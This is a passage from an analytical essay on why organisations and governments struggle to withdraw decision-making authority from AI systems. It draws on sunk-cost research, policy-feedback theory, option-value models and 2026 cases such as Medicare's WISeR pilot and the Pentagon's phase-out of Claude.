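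The basic sunk cost effect has held up better. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* repeated tests of 13 psychological findings with 6,344 people. In one test, as in the original experiment, people were more willing to go to a football game in freezing weather if they imagined having paid for the ticket than if they imagined getting it free. Jackson and colleagues (2018) cite a review of more than 160 studies that found strong evidence linking past spending to escalation. In most research, however, people only say what they would do. Evidence from actual behaviour is still limited and inconsistent, according to *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*.

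These experiments make it plausible that sunk costs would delay the removal of an AI system, but they don't show by how long. Large organisations sometimes abandon failing software projects. The Post Office gave up on its in-house system after the expected cost had risen as much as tenfold. That system was meant to replace Horizon, so reluctance to waste the money already spent on it would have been a reason to keep trying to leave Horizon.

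An organisation can reduce the problem by asking somebody new to review the original decision. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested this advice in a working organisation and found support for it under some conditions. At the benefits agency, a director who had not approved the AI system would still have to count the $40 million cost of removing it, but would have less reason to defend the $60 million spent installing it. A new director might still keep the system for other reasons, such as pressure from staff whose jobs depend on it.

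### The debt behind data centres

Some of the largest investments in AI are in data centres, and companies are increasingly borrowing to build them. The Bank of England has warned that this borrowing adds to the risks facing the financial system.

The cloud companies' debt does not by itself make it harder to take authority back from AI, because they owe the money regardless of what their customers use the chips for. If they had issued $300 billion of bonds at 5% interest, for example, they would pay $15 billion a year in interest whether the benefits agency used AI or caseworkers. If the agency cancels its contract, the data centre's owner can rent the same chips to a drug company or a film studio. The building and its electricity connection could also serve other kinds of computing.

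The investments that tie the agency to its AI system are much smaller, and the agency made most of them itself. They include building software to connect the system to the agency's payment records and training staff to handle the system's errors. Nobody else would pay much for these. A few million dollars of such spending can do more to keep a grant of authority in place than a $10 billion data centre.

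If thousands of organisations stopped using AI in the same year, data centre owners would find it harder to replace them as customers. The rental price of chips would fall, and some owners might be unable to repay their loans. Lenders and cloud companies therefore have a strong interest in keeping overall demand for AI high, but very little in who decides claims at one benefits agency.

Data centres could still make withdrawal relatively more expensive by lowering the price of AI. Arkes and Blumer described how Thomas Edison increased production at his lamp factory in the 1880s. Because so much of the cost was already sunk, making 25% more lamps added only 2% to the factory's total costs. Edison could sell the extra lamps in Europe for less than the average cost of making a lamp and still profit. The owner of idle chips is in a similar position. Suppose an hour of computing costs $3, of which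 $2 goes on the building and chips and $1 on electricity and staff. Once the data centre exists, the owner is better off renting out that hour for $1.50 than leaving the chips idle. If demand for AI fell short of investors' expectations, prices might fall, and going back to caseworkers would then look more expensive by comparison.

A financial crisis could also force some customers to change. If an AI supplier went bankrupt and shut down its service, the benefits agency would lose its system. The supplier's creditors could sell or rent out its chips, so other AI companies would probably still have the computing power to take over the work. An agency that preferred to go back to caseworkers would have to find the money to hire and train them at short notice, possibly during a recession.

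## People and organisations that gain from the delegation

Suppose the director of the benefits agency finds the money to bring back 180 caseworkers. The plan could still fail, because others gain from the AI system and may fight to keep it. Its supplier would lose a contract, the staff who supervise it might lose their jobs, and claimants with simple cases would wait longer for a decision. The people and organisations that gain from a grant of authority and can act to defend it are its *constituency*. Many in this constituency had no stake in the matter until the agency adopted the system.

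### How a policy creates its own defenders

Political scientists use the term *policy feedback* for the ways in which a policy changes later politics. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) reviews research on the subject, including the sociologist Theda Skocpol's history of pensions for veterans of the American Civil War. After legislators made the pensions more generous, the veterans had benefits to defend, and they organised to demand further improvements.

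A policy can also give a group the means to defend itself. In Sweden, the government let trade unions run the unemployment insurance funds, which gave workers a strong reason to join a union. In countries that chose this design, union membership rose quickly and settled at a higher level than elsewhere. If a state let an association of AI suppliers certify which systems are allowed to decide benefit claims, every supplier would have a reason to join, and the association could spend their fees on lobbying.

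Governments sometimes come to depend on information or skilled people that only an outside group can provide, which gives that group influence. After six years, the benefits agency might have to ask its supplier how the system treats seasonal income. It would then rely on the supplier's advice when deciding whether to keep the supplier.

People also make long-term plans around a policy. Since 1939, workers' contributions to US Social Security have paid for the pensions of current retirees. If the government moved to private accounts, workers would have to pay for their parents' retirement while saving for their own. Pierson thought this made large-scale privatisation unthinkable under Ronald Reagan. In Britain, Conservative and Labour governments had replaced each other too often for a comparable scheme to mature, so Margaret Thatcher could shift much more pension provision to the private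 sector. The comparison suggests that how hard a policy is to reverse depends on how long people have planned around it, as well as on how many of them like it.

Most of this evidence comes from individual cases. Pierson acknowledged that nobody knew how common such effects were, or when to expect them.

### Why politics is slow to correct mistakes

In his later article tying path dependence to increasing returns, Pierson argued that four features of politics make increasing returns especially common there. One is that people usually have to act together to achieve anything. Suppose the AI system costs 100,000 claimants $50 each a year in delays and mistakes, or $5 million in total, and earns its supplier $2 million. The supplier has a reason to spend up to $2 million on lobbying. A claimant has little reason to spend even $50, because one person's effort will hardly affect the result and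 claimants benefit from a successful campaign whether or not they contribute.

Organisations are hard to start but often last once they exist. Skocpol found 58 American voluntary associations that had at some time enrolled more than 1% of the population (or half that, for groups open to one sex). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above the threshold for at least five decades. A claimants' association founded before the agency adopts AI would therefore have an advantage over one founded afterwards.

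The second feature is that binding rules cover much of political life, and people often can't escape them by going elsewhere. A benefits claimant, for example, can't switch agencies the way a shopper can switch shops. People adapt by learning skills and forming relationships that suit the rules, and these would lose some of their value if the rules changed.

Third, people with authority can use it to gain more of it. The officials who run the AI system might persuade the director to judge all claim decisions by speed, which would favour the system over caseworkers. The officials' budget would then grow, and they would have more influence over the next rule. Critics may eventually stop objecting because they expect to lose, so a lack of open conflict doesn't prove that everyone is satisfied.

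It is hard to tell what causes success or failure in politics. If more claimants fall behind on their rent, the AI system may be refusing valid claims, rents may have risen, or the legislature may have cut benefits. People tend to accept evidence that fits what they already believe, and politics has no measure like a company's profits to show them when they are wrong.

Pierson also gave reasons why mistakes last longer in politics than in markets. Competition is weaker, since a badly run agency has no rival to take over its claimants. Learning from mistakes is harder because their causes are unclear. Elected officials have short time horizons. In 1981 David Stockman, Reagan's budget director, refused to deal with Social Security's long-term finances because he did not want to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. A benefits director who expects to leave in three years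 has a similar reason not to bring back caseworkers.

Political institutions are also designed to favour the status quo. Legislators may make a programme hard to abolish because they expect their opponents to win power. Governments do sometimes abolish agencies, but one dissatisfied official usually cannot do it alone.

Governments, unlike markets, can order everyone to change together. Pierson's example is Britain's move to metric units, where the main difficulty was coordination and the costs of switching were fairly low. A government could likewise order 40 public bodies to reopen the telephone desks that caseworkers need, so that none would have to wait for the others, though it would still have to pay staff to answer the calls.

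### Four ways an arrangement survives

A powerful constituency is only one reason an arrangement may last. *Path dependence in historical sociology* (Mahoney, 2000) distinguishes explanations based on usefulness, function, power and legitimacy. *Can Path Dependence Explain Institutional Change?* (Ebbinghaus, 2005) builds on this scheme and describes how each of these supports can weaken. The benefits agency's AI system could depend on any of the four.

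| Support | Why the AI system stays | What could weaken the support |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Each office that compares the costs finds the system cheaper to keep | Other offices leave, and the supplier raises its price |
| Function | Other public bodies need its decisions within the hour | Those bodies change their procedures and can wait a week |
| Power | The officials who run it control the technology budget | A new minister gives the budget to someone else |
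| Legitimacy | Staff and claimants see decisions by software as normal and impartial | A scandal over wrongful refusals destroys their trust |

A reformer needs to know which kind of support for the delegation matters most. A study showing that caseworkers cost less than the AI system would undermine support based on cost, but it might not persuade claimants who think that caseworkers have favourites. Ebbinghaus warned that researchers must show that a mechanism is at work before using it to explain why an institution has lasted.

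An arrangement with known faults can still spread if people see it as legitimate. After German reunification, the eastern states copied West Germany's university system, even though criticism of it was growing in the west, because a familiar model helped them attract academics and students. A new benefits agency might adopt AI for a similar reason if respected agencies already used it.

Legitimacy can also make it harder to return decisions to caseworkers than to replace one AI system with another. If people trust software in general to be impartial, a new AI system can inherit that trust, while caseworkers would have to earn it. If people trust only one well-known product, both changes become harder.

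### Fighting harder to keep a policy than to get it

In *Policy Persistence*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 1999, the economists Coate and Morris (1995) argued that people invest in order to benefit from a policy, and will then pay more to keep it than they would have paid to get it. This could explain why farmers might be able to keep a subsidy that they could not have obtained in the first place. The familiar claim that interest groups defend existing policies does not account for that difference.

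Suppose a software company makes $10 million a year from accounting programs. It could switch to selling AI that decides benefit claims, which would bring in $14 million a year if the law required agencies to use AI and $5 million if it did not. Switching in either direction costs $3 million. Requiring agencies to use AI would cost the public $10 million a year. The table shows the company's position for one year, in millions of dollars.

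| | Company still makes accounting software | Company has moved to claims AI |
|---|---|---|
| Profit with the rule | 14 − 3 = 11 | 14 |
| Profit without the rule | 10 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Most it would pay for the rule | 1 | 7 |
| Net loss to society from the rule | 9 | 3 |

In the model, the company can offer a politician a contribution in return for the rule. Suppose the politician values a dollar of contributions as much as a dollar of society's wealth. Before the company moves, the politician would want at least $9 million, and the company would pay at most $1 million, so there is no rule. After the move, the politician would accept as little as $3 million, and the company would pay up to $7 million. The company's maximum rises by $6 million, twice the cost of switching, because it has already paid to enter the business and would have to pay again to leave.

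If the legislature adopts the rule for one year to clear a backlog, the company will move, and the rule will outlast the backlog. Coate and Morris pointed out that politicians who foresee this may reject a temporary policy that would have helped everyone. An agency might likewise turn down a useful AI pilot because it doubts that the pilot would ever end.

Only the company lobbies in the model. If the public were organised too, its offers would prevent the harmful rule. A politician who cared only about society's wealth would also reject the rule, while one who cared only about contributions would have adopted it from the start.

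An earlier rule can affect a later one only if switching is difficult or expensive. A contractor that has built its whole business around one agency's use of AI therefore has more reason to defend that use than a company that sells a general-purpose model to thousands of customers. The contractor would also resist losing the work to a rival AI company. The AI industry as a whole has more reason to resist the withdrawal of AI than a change of supplier, because the new supplier would still be one of its members.

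### When people don't know whether they would gain

Some people defend an arrangement because they don't know how they would fare without it. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) showed how this uncertainty can defeat a change that would benefit most people. Suppose 100 claimants vote on whether to revoke the AI system's authority. Forty of them have disputed claims and know they would each gain 1 unit. Of the other 60, 20 would gain 1 and 40 would lose 1, but none of them knows which group they are in.

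Each of the 60 therefore expects a result of (20 − 40)/60, or −1/3 of a unit, and votes against revocation. Revocation fails by 60 votes to 40, although 60 of the 100 people would have gained and the group as a whole would have been 20 units better off. This can happen when voters are rational and no more cautious than usual, even if they know that most people would gain.

Uncertainty can also lead people to accept a change that harms most of them. In another of the paper's examples, scaled to 100 people, 10 know that they will gain. Of the other 90, 20 will gain 0.3 and 70 will lose 0.067, but none of them knows which group they are in. They gain slightly on average, so everyone votes in favour. The 70 losers then find out that they have lost and can repeal the change. When people reject a change, nobody finds out who would have gained, so the next vote starts from the same uncertainty.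 This bias favours whatever is already in place, so it could also have kept the agency from adopting AI.

Fernandez and Rodrik wanted to explain why businesses that had opposed opening the economy to trade later became the strongest defenders of the reforms. This happened in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments had imposed them.

In *Resistance to Reform*, a 2004 comment on the paper, the economist Antonio Ciccone objected that uncertainty need not favour the status quo, because people adapt to a reform once it has passed. In his account, some workers move to the industry that gains and then vote to keep the reform, even though they would have opposed it if they had known the cost of moving. If the benefits agency brought back caseworkers, the new staff and the charities that had learned to work with them might similarly defend the change.

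The government could reduce the uncertainty by bringing back caseworkers in a single district for a year. If this showed all 100 claimants how they would fare, 60 would vote for revocation. The government could also promise to compensate the losers. If each of the 60 winners paid two-thirds of a unit, the 40 losers could get back everything they lost.

The uncertainty is usually smaller when one AI system replaces another. The agency can run the new system on last year's claims and tell people how its decisions differ from the old system's, but it can't do the same with caseworkers it hasn't hired.

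### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed the older model GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested that the new model felt colder, and some described the old one as a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users.

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. With hundreds of millions of users, that could still be several hundred thousand people. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead.

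These users were defending one AI model against replacement by another from the same company. Most of them wanted companionship or help with writing, so they had not granted GPT-4o authority in the sense used here, although anyone who let it make personal decisions for them had. Their success lasted about six months. By the second protest, most users had moved to newer models, which probably made it easier for OpenAI to refuse. No law or contract required the company to keep GPT-4o available to them.

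People can also become attached to a particular model at work, as when some military users resisted giving up Claude in 2026. This attachment makes the model harder to replace, even when the new system is just as capable.

### Contractors paid by results

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, traditionally pays for most procedures without requiring doctors to ask permission first. On 1 January 2026 a federal pilot called WISeR began to require advance approval, or *prior authorisation*, for more than a dozen procedures in six states. The government had announced it in June 2025, within days of celebrating a promise by private insurers to use prior authorisation less, as Yaver (2026) noted in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*

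Private contractors review requests for Medicare coverage, and the government invited them to use AI. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that their pay depends on "requests that did not result in a paid claim". This gives contractors a financial reason to refuse requests, although they lose their payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. A clinician must review every denial, so the AI system holds authority over refusals only if clinicians approve its proposals out of habit.

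Federal officials say that prior authorisation can reduce fraud and contain costs. In *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), doctors and patients complain of errors and red tape. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for records of Medicare's AI prior authorisation pilot and obtained about 1,000 pages. The group says they show widespread delays and denials of care (Cohen, 2026, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*). It opposes the way the government has run the pilot, but the government itself wrote to four of the six contractors between January and March with concerns about backlogs, missing paperwork or patterns of denials.

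Within six months of the pilot's launch, the House Appropriations Committee voted to block it, as Olsen (2026) reported on 10 June in *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*. On 16 July the Senate voted along party lines to reject a Democratic attempt to end it (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*), and the pilot continued.

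The contractors gain from the authority to review these requests. They have little reason to care which AI model they use, and they would be paid on the same basis if nurses did all the work, though their costs would be higher. If the pilot ended, they would lose this income. As in Coate and Morris's model, they also have more to lose now than when they applied, because they have hired staff and built software for the pilot.

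The contractors' side won in the Senate, but this doesn't show that they influenced the vote. Republicans may simply have been supporting a Republican administration's programme. Practical obstacles don't explain the result very well, because the older way of paying claims still operated in the other 44 states and the government could have returned to it fairly easily. A grant of authority can therefore survive for political reasons well before an organisation depends on it.

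### Companies that spend on elections

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the 2026 US elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments. It favoured a single national framework for AI instead of separate state laws. In February 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Meta, the owner of Facebook, planned to spend $65 million on state elections.

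State AI laws probably helped unite these companies. Pierson described an earlier case, which the political scientist David Vogel had studied. In the early 1970s, Congress passed regulations that applied to many industries at once. Executives became more aware of their common interests, and they founded or revived organisations such as the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce to represent those interests.

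Leading the Future defended the freedom to develop and use AI in general, not any particular system or grant of authority. Its donors compete with one another, so they have no shared interest in which company's model decides claims at a benefits agency, but they would have one in opposing a law that required caseworkers to decide all claims. The industry is also divided. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards.

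It's too early to say whether the spending worked, because the members of Congress elected in November don't take office until January 2027. Winning individual races would be weak evidence, since candidates win for many reasons. A better test is whether Congress overrides state AI laws. In early December, none of the three main congressional proposals to regulate the most advanced AI would have overridden stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

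### Constituencies against AI

Policies create opponents as well as defenders. WISeR united doctors, patients and a digital-rights group against it, and data centres have united their neighbours in the same way. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures in 10 states to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained of higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

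Data centres are easier to organise against than many other uses of AI. People who live near one are affected by the same noise and demand for water, and they can meet in the same town hall and vote on the same ballot. Claimants whom an AI system has wrongly refused live in different places and may not know about one another, and some may not even know that software made the decision.

The voters who rejected data centres did not take authority away from any AI system. The benefits agency's system can run on computers in another state, and a person who worries about the local water supply may be happy to let AI decide claims.

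## Why the evidence often comes after reversal has become expensive

The benefits agency could most easily have taken authority back from its AI system in the first month, when all 200 caseworkers still worked there, but it also knew least about the system then. By the time auditors or courts establish that a system does harm, an organisation may have spent years adapting to it. The High Court's ruling on Horizon's errors, for example, came 20 years after Fujitsu began supplying the software.

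### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, 1996). Collingridge used the example of the car. In 1908 people could still have changed its design and use fairly easily, but nobody could have foreseen its effect on air quality. Today the effects are obvious, but whole cities depend on cars.

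Collingridge called the growing difficulty *entrenchment*. Other technologies adapt to the new one, as complements do to an AI system, so changing it means changing them too. He also described a "hedging circle", which *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) illustrates with electricity. Planners who fear shortages build enough power stations to meet a generous forecast. Consumers get used to plentiful electricity, and demand rises to match. Similarly, if AI lowers the cost of each decision, the benefits agency might start reassessing claimants so often that its workload rises from 4,000 decisions a week to 16,000. Returning those decisions to people would then take 800 caseworkers instead of 200.

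Collingridge advised people to favour *corrigible* decisions, meaning those whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply, because he didn't expect better forecasting to solve the problem. That means preferring options with low fixed costs, and many small units over a few large ones. He was wary of projects that take a long time to build or need specialised infrastructure. An agency following his advice might introduce AI one office at a time on short contracts, though it would probably pay more per claim.

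Croy objected that if nobody can predict a technology's harms, nobody can tell how much flexibility is worth paying for. In 1908, people could not have foreseen the air pollution or estimated the cost of monitoring it. Croy more modestly advised making sure that at least some of the options under development are easy to correct.

The dilemma also applies to some harms more than others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, notes that new technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. For example, regulators already understood many pollutants, so they could control new sources of them, though they usually started late. Control was slower and more contentious when scientists discovered a new way of causing harm, such as the damage chlorofluorocarbons do to the ozone layer, which they found in the 1970s. Control is also harder when the harm depends on how people respond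 to a technology. An AI system that decides claims could cause both familiar and unfamiliar harms. An agency can check for wrongful refusals before it starts using the system, but it can't observe in advance how claimants will change their behaviour.

### What a late discovery costs

Suppose revoking the AI system's authority would cost the agency $2 million on the first day, and that this cost doubles every year. The system may have a hidden flaw that would do $2 million of harm a year indefinitely. At 5% interest, the future harm has a present value of $40 million whenever the agency finds the flaw. The last column of the table shows what the right to revoke is worth at the start, assuming a 10% chance that the flaw exists and ignoring interest before its discovery.

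| Year in which the agency finds the flaw | Cost of revoking | Gain from revoking | Value of the right to revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2 million | $38 million | $3.8 million |
| 1 | $4 million | $36 million | $3.6 million |
| 3 | $16 million | $24 million | $2.4 million |
| 4 | $32 million | $8 million | $0.8 million |
| 5 | $64 million | None | Nothing |

The agency should revoke the system's authority if it finds the flaw in year 3, but live with the flaw if it finds it in year 5. Revocation stops being worthwhile when 2 × 2^*t* = 40, after about 4.3 years. The director's legal power stays the same throughout, but it is worth $2.4 million if the evidence will arrive in year 3 and nothing if it will arrive in year 5.

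An audit is therefore most valuable when it speeds up discovery close to the deadline. Finding the flaw in year 3 instead of year 4 adds $1.6 million to the value of the right, compared with only $0.2 million for finding it at the start instead of in year 1.

The deadline depends on the cost continuing to double. If it rose by 50% a year instead, the agency would have about 7.4 years. If it levelled off at $30 million, revoking would be worthwhile however late the agency found the flaw, and the right would never be worth less than $1 million. Levelling off at $50 million would not help, because the cost would already have passed $40 million. The cost might also fall, for example because AI makes the connected software cheaper to rewrite. If it halved from $64 million to $32 million between years 5 and 6, an agency that had found the flaw too late could tolerate the flaw for another year and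 then revoke.

An agency can have more time to replace an AI system than to go back to caseworkers. Suppose switching to another AI system never costs more than $5 million, while the cost of going back to caseworkers keeps doubling. If a flaw affects only one supplier's model, the agency can fix it in any year by switching. But every AI system might be vulnerable to the same forged documents, or claimants might stop appealing because they can't talk to a person. Switching suppliers wouldn't solve either problem, so the agency would have to discover it within 4.3 years.

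These figures also partly answer Croy's objection. If the agency expects to find any flaw in year 5, it would be worth spending up to $2.4 million at the start to keep the cost of revoking down to $16 million. If the chance of a flaw were only 1%, that limit would be $240,000. Croy is right that the agency has to predict something, but a rough estimate may be enough to rule out spending far too much or nothing at all.

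### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists studied a similar problem in decisions about wilderness. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher considered land that people could develop now or later but never restore. If people will learn more about the land's value, keeping it undeveloped has an extra benefit, because they can use what they learn when they decide whether to develop it. This benefit is the *option value*, which Arrow and Fisher called "quasi-option value". Claude Henry published a related analysis the same year.

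Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it as the difference between two averages:

option value = E[max(*develop*, *preserve*)] − max(E[*develop*], E[*preserve*]),

where E means the expected value. The first part is the expected result of choosing after the uncertainty is resolved, and the second is the result of choosing now on the basis of averages. The difference is never negative, because people can always ignore what they learn.

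Suppose the benefits agency can commit to AI now or wait a year, when it will know whether the system is flawed. After that year, a sound system would be worth $10 million more than caseworkers and a flawed one $30 million less. If the chance of a flaw is 10%, committing now yields an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30, or $6 million, after the first year. An agency that waits will adopt only a sound system, so it can expect 0.9 × 10, or $9 million. The $3 million difference is the option value, and the agency should commit now only if the first year of using AI is worth more than that.

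Irreversibility therefore counts against adopting early, but going ahead may still be right, as Arrow and Fisher stressed. Making reversal cheaper strengthens the case for adopting early. If the agency could undo its decision for $5 million, a flaw would cost it $5 million instead of $30 million, and the first year would have to be worth only $500,000 to justify adopting early.

### A model that favours slow adoption

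Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied this kind of reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. Sectors already using it may then be unable to switch back. In one of their examples, secondary schools might find it impossible to roll back language models even after learning that the models harm students.

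In the model, a sector should adopt the new technology once

yearly gain > *μλη* × loss from being stuck,

where *μ* is the current estimate of the chance that a disaster will ever happen, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back. With the starting values in their numerical example, *μ* is 20%, *λ* is 5% and *η* is 50%. If being stuck would cost a sector $1 billion, it should wait until the new technology's yearly gain exceeds $5 million. If *η* were 10%, a gain of $1 million would be enough. If every sector could switch back freely, *η* would be zero, and each should adopt as soon as the new technology was better.

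In the example, the estimated chance of a disaster falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40. The best policy is to adopt slowly at first and then faster. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Faster improvement slows adoption here because a more capable technology does more damage when misused, and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefits are far in the future. If the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement speeds up adoption instead.

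These periods are illustrations, not forecasts, and Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge huge uncertainty about the values they are based on. They also assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how many sectors use the technology. They defend this by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread, but they accept that society might learn more from early use.

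### When people learn by using AI

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changed that assumption. Its model has two periods, and people can discover harm only by using AI in the first, not by waiting. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this equals the share of the economy that has adopted it.

The table shows how much of the economy should adopt AI in the first period in the model, assuming a benefit of 1 and a possible harm of 4 in each period and ignoring interest. Some formulas in the January 2024 draft don't follow from its payoffs, so these figures use the payoffs directly.

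| Chance that AI is harmful | Nobody can learn | People learn by use and can reverse | People learn by use and can't reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 28% | 0% | 100% | 43% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

At a 30% chance of harm, using AI in the first period loses 0.2 on average, because 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. If adoption is reversible, people drop AI when it proves harmful and otherwise gain 1 in the second period. The average gain in that period is 0.7, so it makes sense to accept the early loss in order to learn. If adoption is irreversible, people learn the same thing too late to make much use of it, and the best choice is not to start.

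Gans reaches different conclusions from Acemoglu and Lensman, but in both models irreversibility makes an optimist adopt more slowly. The models differ mainly in where the evidence comes from. Gans calls Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption "lab learning" and thinks it suits products such as drugs, which people can test before sale. The assumption suits a social media algorithm less well, since the algorithm's broader effects on behaviour may appear only once many people use it.

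Environmental economists had the same disagreement in the 1980s. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, accepted that the case for some development is stronger if people can learn only by developing. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the sea, but biologists can study the medicinal value of wild plants without clearing the land. Fisher and Hanemann added that the amount of development needed for learning also matters, because a few exploratory wells may be enough.

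*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In its model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it favors the technology more than society does, for instance because it doesn't bear all the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo found that society gets the best worst-case outcome from a cap on how fast the technology can grow, adjusted as evidence arrives. If the firm's private information makes it go slower than the cap, society benefits too. The phases of Utah's prescription pilots resemble such a cap, except that the state can still go back, unlike the firm in the model.

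### Does caution prevent learning?

An agency that keeps AI out of its decisions forgoes the benefits and may never discover the harms that appear only in use. This is a serious objection to waiting, but a weaker one to starting small. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares full deployment, a limited pilot and waiting. In its model, a pilot is better than waiting exactly when what the organisation learns is worth more than the pilot costs. Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, modelled how companies learn to use AI well, not how they discover its harms, but a pilot can reveal harms too.

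Suppose an AI system makes a certain serious error in 1 of every 1,000 claims. An agency that checks 3,000 of the system's decisions has a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. A pilot that handles 200 claims a week, all of them checked, would take 15 weeks to reach 3,000. Full use, at 4,000 claims a week, would produce that many decisions in less than a week, but someone has to check them. Once only 20 caseworkers are left, they can check at most 400 a week. Full use would then produce evidence at most twice as fast as the pilot, while making it much harder to act on.

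A small pilot can't reveal harms that appear only when AI is widely used. Claimants may learn to word their claims to suit the system only after thousands of others have done so, and other public bodies won't close their telephone desks because of one pilot. For harms like these, the agency could use AI widely but limit how quickly reversal becomes more expensive. Keeping all 200 caseworkers for an extra year could cost half as much as rebuilding their office later, so it would be worth the money only if the agency was at least 50% likely to need them back that year. Keeping a claim form that people can read costs far less, so even a small chance of going back could justify it.

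## What happened when authority was withdrawn

When the US military decided in February 2026 to stop using Claude, no other company's AI model was running on its classified networks. Within days, the US was at war with Iran. Contractors expected replacing Claude to take a year or more, but the Pentagon reported in September that about 90% of the classified work had already moved to other models.

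### The dispute over terms

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The military's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not directly see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

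In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses", and Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law was not written for AI surveillance. He also repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

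On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and allowed six months for the phase-out. He made the formal determination on 3 March. Two days later the Pentagon confirmed that it had notified the company (Toropin, 2026).

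Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The California court ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The litigation continues, and in October Vincent (2026) reported in DefenseScoop that 17 former officials had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

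Neither court questioned the Pentagon's right to choose a different AI supplier, and the California judge wrote that this right was undisputed. In April, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), because doing so would force the military to keep dealing with an unwanted supplier during a war. The military therefore had the legal power to drop Claude from the start, and it needed months mostly because of the practical work involved.

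### How much authority Claude held

The Pentagon mainly used Claude to summarise large numbers of intelligence reports and find patterns in them, a source told CBS News (*Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, described it as more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. Claude ran on top of existing software, and nobody had connected it to anything that could fire a weapon.

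On paper, people made the decisions. Whether Claude's summaries settled some of them in practice depends on how closely people checked. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them, with a human still involved. If 100 officers each spent eight hours a day reviewing a thousand targets between them, they could spend 48 minutes on each target. Ten officers would have less than five minutes per target and would probably have to take much of the analysis on trust. Without knowing how many officers reviewed the targets, it is hard to say how much authority the military was taking away from Claude.

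### A deadline that moved

Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, sent commanders a memo that gave them 180 days, or until 2 September. On 2 April Davies issued an almost identical memo that restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The April version no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply chain risk.

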